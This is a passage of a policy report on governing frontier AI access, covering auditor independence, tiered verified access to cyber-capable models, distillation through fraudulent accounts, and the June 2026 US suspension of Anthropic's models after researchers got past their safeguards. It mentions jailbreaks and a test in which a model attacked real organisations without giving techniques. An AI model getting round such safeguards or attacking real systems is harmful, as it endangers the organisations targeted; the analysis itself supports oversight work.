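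A long ban on former AI company staff working as auditors would exclude many of the few qualified people. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them. For example, it could bar former staff for two years from auditing their old employer but not its competitors. It would also require them to sell their shares in any AI company, since an engineer with $5 million of stock has a financial interest in the result of the audit, however long ago they left.

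FRONTIER would require verification organisations to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders, but it leaves the details to regulation and sets no cooling-off period itself. Its yearly auditors would have to list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verification organisations were. Readers can discount a biased report if they know who paid for it, but disclosure does not make the report more accurate. The funding rules should also cover donations from people who own shares in AI companies, and gifts of model access and computing credits, which METR accepts and discloses.

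### Liability, and protection for good-faith testers

The FRONTIER Act would let people sue a licensed verification organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Families could not sue just because the organisation had missed an obvious fault and someone had died. An organisation that had followed the rules would be immune. If a catastrophe destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the organisation. The bill gives the yearly auditors no such protection.

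Defenders of immunity usually argue that one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, so without protection few would enter the market and insurers might not cover them. That is a fair reason to limit damages but a weak one to excuse negligence, especially when the developer may have picked the auditor for being undemanding. ARI would relax liability only while the government was examining the same risks itself, and would reduce the protection once the public depended on private verifiers. Another option is to make a negligent auditor liable up to a fixed multiple of its fee and require it to carry insurance for that amount, which would give insurers a reason to check how carefully the auditor works.

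People who test models without a contract need a different kind of protection. A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, provided testers follow established good practice. The condition matters because even professionals at UK AISI ran a test in July in which a model attacked real organisations. A law could protect testers who use their own isolated systems, take no user data and tell the developer about a flaw before publishing it.

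The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists no safe harbour in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the government in confidence, but a researcher who reported one could still face a legal claim over the test that uncovered the problem.

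## Identifying users who want sensitive capabilities

Good-faith testers and criminals often ask a model for the same thing, so a developer that looks only at the request has to help both or refuse both. Under identified access, the developer also considers who is asking and why.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for working code to exploit a known flaw in React, a widely used set of web tools. A defender needs such code to check that a repair works, but an attacker could use it against any site without the repair. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused the request. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for more closely vetted users, built a tool to attack the live site and tested it on a local copy.

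How often models carry out sensitive requests can differ greatly between access tiers. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out advanced hacking requests 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% for users in the lower trusted tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the upper tier, did so 95% of the time. Limiting the most dangerous uses therefore depends almost entirely on who gets into the upper tier.

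### What a small testing firm goes through

Suppose companies pay a firm run by four people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The firm uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which keeps routing the firm's questions to a weaker model.

Anthropic's automated classifiers check each request for offensive hacking, much of biology and some kinds of AI development before Fable answers it. If they find any, an older Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Most people can put up with an occasional false alarm, and they don't have to prove who they are. The testing firm can't do its job without the requests that the classifiers block.

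The firm therefore applies for Red Team Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It provides its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying verifies their own identity. Because the firm is small, it may also need a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, over screenshots or LinkedIn profiles.

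A user's purpose is harder to check. The firm describes its work, but Anthropic can't easily tell whether the owner of a network has agreed to a particular test. OpenAI limits its scheme to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, but a criminal would agree to that condition too. A developer could ask a website's owner to confirm permission by posting a code on the site, as some other online services already do.

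Once the firm is approved, up to 75 of its people may use the more permissive models, including Mythos 5.2, but only for the firm's own security. The firm needs separate approval to use them in client work, which is nearly all it does. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it can limit or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

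### Who qualifies and who decides

Anthropic began with a much more selective scheme. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

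In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its new verification programme. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Trusted Access, which has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Anthropic |
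| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research | OpenAI |

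Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI lets some people repeat the identity check, but says its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Neither company's published rules provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

Verification sometimes fails. OpenAI removed access from some individual members after it found a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being refused. According to the post, support staff had no way to escalate the case, and Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher immediately. This is only one person's account, but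 it fits OpenAI's stated policy.

Not telling applicants why they failed fits less well with the principles in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Without an explanation, applicants can't tell whether the criteria were objective.

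Some critics think companies shouldn't choose who gets access at all. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that a British regulator answerable to parliament should have decided which British businesses got Mythos early. But governments can be just as opaque. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) complained in August that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models under the informal US process, with no published eligibility criteria. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons and an appeal when the government restricts a model. Users whom a developer turns away have a similar claim to both. An outside body could hear their appeals, while the developer still makes the first decision, since it has to make thousands of them quickly.

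### Banks, cloud companies and DNA makers

Banks already face a version of this problem. They verify a new customer's identity, then monitor the account and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. The monitoring matters because a money launderer may have a valid passport.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed something similar for companies that rent out computing power. These providers would have to report foreign customers' transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models with potential for malicious hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, says providers would have to identify every customer but verify only the foreign ones, and that their foreign resellers would also need identification programmes. An attacker with an American front company might therefore avoid verification. The rule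 was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

DNA synthesis is a closer comparison, because the maker can examine both the customer and the order. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would require this screening (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). It would also require ways to detect split orders, in which someone buys parts of a dangerous virus from different makers so that no single order looks alarming (ARI, 2026). Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $750,000.

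Users can hide an attack by splitting it into separate requests. One could ask OpenAI's model to find a software flaw and Anthropic's to write the exploit, or spread the requests over ten accounts. To catch this, developers would have to share information about suspicious users, as banks sometimes do, and honest users would lose some privacy.

### Why a 99% accurate check mostly flags honest people

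Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check catches 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false flags = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged applicants is malicious. If the developer refused them all, it would turn away 9,999 honest people to stop 99 attackers. The check is still useful, because only one attacker remains among the 989,902 people who passed. But a flag only justifies a closer look and doesn't prove bad intent.

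If reviewers gave everyone flagged a second, equally accurate check whose mistakes were independent of the first's, they would refuse about 98 attackers and 100 honest people. At two hours per case, the second checks would take ten people a year. In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because someone who has recently changed their name or works from a country with poor public records might fail both checks for the same reason.

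A 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because identity checks are better at detecting fake documents than harmful intent. If 40 of the 100 attackers used stolen identities, and the check missed all of them but caught 99% of the rest, about 41 would gain access.

Tiers reduce the number of flagged applicants to investigate. If only 2,000 organisations apply for the most dangerous capabilities and 20 are malicious, the same check flags about 20 attackers and 20 honest applicants, few enough for staff to investigate properly. Honest applicants who are flagged can often use a lower tier in the meantime, so a false flag harms them less than a complete ban would.

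### Privacy, small defenders and stolen accounts

Vetted users give up a lot of privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks individuals' government identity documents, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Users' prompts can be even more sensitive than this identity data, because a security team's logs may describe flaws that nobody has repaired. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep business customers' traffic on models of that class for 30 days, record every time a person viewed it and not use it for training. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

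These measures help companies more than they help a researcher who investigates government spyware and doesn't want anyone to have their name on record. A professional body could vouch for the researcher without revealing their identity to the developer, and the developer could stop trusting the body if its members misused their access. The researcher's prompts might still reveal who they are. Developers can't fully protect anonymous research while requiring users to be identified, which is a good reason to restrict as few capabilities as possible.

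Small and foreign cybersecurity defenders may not get access to sensitive capabilities at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

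OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. So a defender in an authoritarian country could lose access because of their government's conduct. Nationality alone is also a poor basis for a rule. After a US order in June restricted access to Anthropic's models by nationality, the company couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough to keep serving anyone.

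One response is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return a list of flaws or a suggested repair. The customer can't instruct the model to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and, according to StateScoop, up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US. The products should work well for routine scanning, but they won't help much when a small team needs to explore an unfamiliar attack freely.

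Attackers can also use the access of someone who has already been approved. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April partly through a contractor's access. OpenAI now requires individual members to use a physical security key, which makes a stolen password far less useful. The key doesn't stop a member who rents out the account or an approved employee who turns to crime. In those cases the developer has to notice a change in behaviour, such as an account that has always examined one company's software starting to probe foreign banks.

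### Models that anyone can download

Identified access works only while the developer runs the model, since people who download the weights don't have to give anyone their name.

Even when a model is only hosted, another company can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic closed them. One of the companies, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic is describing its competitors, but the episode still shows that banning one account achieves little.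 Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning and has strengthened verification for research and education accounts. A patient competitor might still collect ordinary-looking answers through real customers.

Access rules therefore mostly give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders can do a lot in that time if they get access early and have enough staff to make the repairs.

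The case for a restriction weakens once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June and used it to identify flaws, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same ones. Withholding this help in Fable would mainly have inconvenienced honest users. Identity checks for a task are hard to justify if a freely downloadable model does it just as well.

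Cloud companies could identify some people who use downloaded models, because the largest models need computers that few individuals own. The companies would know who rented the machines but not necessarily what the renters used them for, and they could not identify anyone who had enough hardware of their own.

### How an outsider could test the checks

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* offers a useful model for checking whether AI developers follow their own access rules. The bill provides for audits of how DNA makers screen orders and customers, with adversarial tests at random intervals. Companies that kept failing could lose their certification. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that such tests are necessary because an earlier federal scheme let makers vouch for themselves, which left dangerous gaps.

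An AI regulator could authorise testers to apply under the names of invented security firms, some with forged certificates. If the developer's staff wrongly approved 5% of these firms, 60 applications would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The testers could then use an approved account to stage an attack on an isolated network and measure how long the developer took to notice. They could also send the same hacking requests from ordinary and approved accounts to confirm that the two tiers give different access.

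OpenAI has already given CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine its capabilities and safeguards. To check how the company vets its users, auditors would also need records of approvals, refusals and withdrawals of access. They could find out how many people wrongly gained access because of OpenAI's verification fault and what those people did with it.

Testers should also submit genuine applications from small firms and foreign researchers, because a developer could pass all the other tests by refusing nearly everyone.

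## The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the review system around it

Developers usually decide for themselves who may use their models' most sensitive capabilities. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic by barring foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government had published no criteria for such a decision, and it withheld the review framework it finished in August.

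### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack and a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate any model above a threshold on the test a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days.

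Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and perhaps long before the public sees it. The White House had reportedly planned on 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later. A company could easily have misread the disclaimer as a promise that the government would not stop a release.

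### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

Relations between Anthropic and officials were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

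Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report.

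Anthropic and the White House describe 12 June differently. Anthropic's side says that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. White House officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and fix the problem. By their account, Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that officials gave the company verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m. and had shut down both models by about 10 p.m.

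### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

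US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered foreigners in the US, such as a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Since Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, it cut off access for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

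Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can send this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, privately and without writing a general rule, so it can act quickly.

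It is doubtful that either provision covers what the department did. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

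The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model by distillation if it collects enough of the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With a lot of effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. It is also unclear why a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries should block a civilian in a country it doesn't name, such as Norway.

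Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. The government hasn't abandoned its legal theory. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026).

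### The evidence on each side

When Anthropic tested weaker models, they found the same flaws Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic noted that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's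 export controls on Anthropic*.

The government has not published its own analysis. Kessler said the decision came from an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's work seems unlikely to have supported the suspension, unless officials had other evidence.

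*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing one source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would at least explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's safeguards doesn't matter much for a model that has fewer of them. It would be a weaker reason to take Fable away from the public.

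On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak added little danger. But officials had about a day to judge it, and the company's case for releasing Fable depended on the safeguards that Amazon had just bypassed. A pause of a few days to compare Fable with weaker models would have been easy to defend.

### How Anthropic got its models back

The suspension lasted much longer than that. Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved US organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter credited "significant progress" and mentioned, without details, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards. Fable remained suspended, so the model with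 fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine programming. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

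Outsiders can't tell whether the filter or the promises persuaded the department, so another developer in the same position wouldn't know whether it had to repair a fault or improve its relations with officials.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company limited the launch at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do. OpenAI judged Sol, the strongest version, to be below its Critical threshold for hacking. But on one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens.

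OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch twelve days later, on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This went more smoothly than the suspension, since no customer lost a model they were already using. But a request is even harder to challenge than a letter, because OpenAI had no order to take to court. The public never learned what test the model had to pass. De Mooy adds that nobody had defined when the review began, what could extend it or what would happen when time ran out.

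### How the review works now

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August and that those companies accepted the arrangement. Other developers did not get to see the framework. Some may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

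*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the process from the executive order and leaks, chiefly those in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

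| Step | What the order and leaks describe | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is covered | The NSA director decides, using a classified hacking test. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold; the framework has no clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk" |
| Government examination | Up to 30 days, with secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's staff | When the period starts and whether officials can extend it |
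| Choosing early users | The developer and the government choose trusted partners together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Reaching a conclusion | Officials from several offices take part | Who has the final say, and what follows if they object |

Most rules on frontier models focus on public release, so the most surprising part is that a developer would agree to limit its own staff's use of a model during the review. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the public version, but it also means that staff may have used earlier versions for months before the review starts.

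The framework covers models that the developer can switch off within hours, but excludes those with publicly downloadable weights, which nobody can recall after release. The White House may have reasoned that it can't control downloads, but it could still examine these models before developers publish the weights.

Allied governments don't know much more than the public does. Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to enabling timely access to frontier models for security work. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, but they listed none and did not commit to publishing any.

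### What the suspension cost users and allies

Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running, so few businesses could have depended on it completely. But Legion says its Canadian teams' loss of access did significant harm. Other companies learned that they could lose access to a US supplier's best model in an evening.

The suspension hurt foreign defenders more than attackers who used other models, because those attackers could carry on as before. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House also argues that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do.

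RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that such cut-offs may push countries towards building their own models or adopting downloadable Chinese ones. It contrasts the American approach with the EU's, where the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers published in the AI Act.

### The case for secrecy and the charge of hidden licensing

The government has real security reasons to look at models early. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US government systems. An official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level had to go through the administration so it could check that its own defences were strong enough. A few weeks' warning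 could be very useful for checking them.

Some secrecy also makes sense because it stops developers from training on the test and keeps foreign spies from learning which attacks the US fears most. Flexibility lets the government act quickly. Lutnick sent his letter a day after Jassy's call, and Kessler explained that the letter did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application would. Writing a general rule would have taken much longer.

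None of this explains why the whole framework has to be secret. The order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked, a White House official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials could announce how long a review lasts, who decides and how a developer can object without revealing any test questions.

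The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. It points out that the government now sets the standard, chooses the early users and approves the release date, and that companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly fears favouritism, because an administration could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

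Anthropic's history with the government makes that fear harder to dismiss. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks, who advises Trump, denied that this dispute influenced the suspension. If the administration had published criteria, it could have supported his denial by showing that it would have treated any other company the same way.

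"Licensing" fairly describes the arrangement for the few companies with the best closed models, even if no law requires them to take part. They are in some ways worse off than licence applicants, who can normally read the standard and learn why they failed. The arrangement is also a weaker safety measure than a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, and a company that expects friendly treatment has less to fear from declining.

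On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the export control law requires. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was necessary. Five weeks after the letter, three of the four members introduced bills to put emergency suspension or shutdown into law.

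## Published criteria for authorising and suspending access

The bills that followed the June suspension would put the government's powers over models into law, but they differ on what those powers would be. Depending on the bill, officials would have to approve a model before release, could block a release after the developer gives notice, or could order a developer to stop using a model already running. The choice affects who bears the burden of proof and who benefits when officials miss a deadline.

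### Approving, blocking and suspending

Under prior approval, a model stays off the market until the regulator agrees to its release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The developer has to show that the model is acceptable, so doubt counts against release. If the regulator only has a power to block, the developer can release the model on a known date unless officials find a reason to stop it. Under an emergency order, the government also has to justify its decision, though often only after the model has gone offline.

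The table shows how each power usually works. A law can change any of these defaults.

| Power | Who has to prove their case | If the regulator is late | Internal deployment | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Developer | Release waits | Escapes the rule unless internal use also needs approval | MONITOR |
| Block after notice | Government | Release goes ahead | Covered only if the developer must give notice of internal use | Revised FRONTIER, SAFE, the Senate talks |
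| Emergency suspension | Government | The model keeps running until an order arrives | Depends on the wording; July FRONTIER covers it | July FRONTIER, AI Kill Switch Act, SAFE |

The main gap in a rule about releases is that it doesn't cover internal deployment. Schiff promises oversight of AI "development" in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, but the approval that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release. SAFE's tests would also cover internal use. Its sponsors want what Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with due process for developers.

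Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a regulator misses its deadline for reviewing a model. If officials have 30 days to examine a hosted model and haven't finished, it is reasonable to let the release go ahead, because they can still suspend the model later. A developer that plans to publish the weights should have to wait for approval, because no later order could recall the copies.

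Developers would generally prefer the government to carry the burden of proof. Anthropic publicly supports a power to block dangerous releases, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers arguably makes it legally harder to prevent them than it is today.

### Emergency powers in two July bills

Two House bills set out emergency powers in detail, the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

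| | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Chance to respond beforehand | Yes, unless the risk is too urgent | None required |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | None |
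| Review by the department | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer within five days; silence means refusal |
| Review by a court | Only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | Available immediately, but the developer must file within 60 days |
| Conditions for restoring access | Stated in the order | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

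Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. At the hearing, it could see all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons.

Delay would mostly help the developer. If the developer had asked for a hearing, the Secretary couldn't issue a final order before deciding the case, and the provisional order would lapse within 45 days. The Secretary couldn't then issue another provisional order on the same facts. The office would need enough staff to meet these deadlines, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on that point.

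FRONTIER is weakest in the first 45 days. Courts couldn't review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final one existed. If the Secretary withdrew the provisional order before then, no judge would ever consider whether it was otherwise lawful. The June suspension lasted 18 days. Under FRONTIER, Congress would have received a copy of such an order within three days, but the public would have seen only the decision that lifted it.

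The Kill Switch Act would let a developer challenge an order in court immediately, but the deadline for doing so is 60 days after the order, and orders wouldn't expire. A developer that repaired its model on day 70 would have no stated way to restore access to it.

The triggers are also open to broad interpretation. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the bill sets no minimum probability. Only the risk, not the harm, has to be present or impending, so a Secretary could argue that a model qualifies today because of an attack that might happen in three years.

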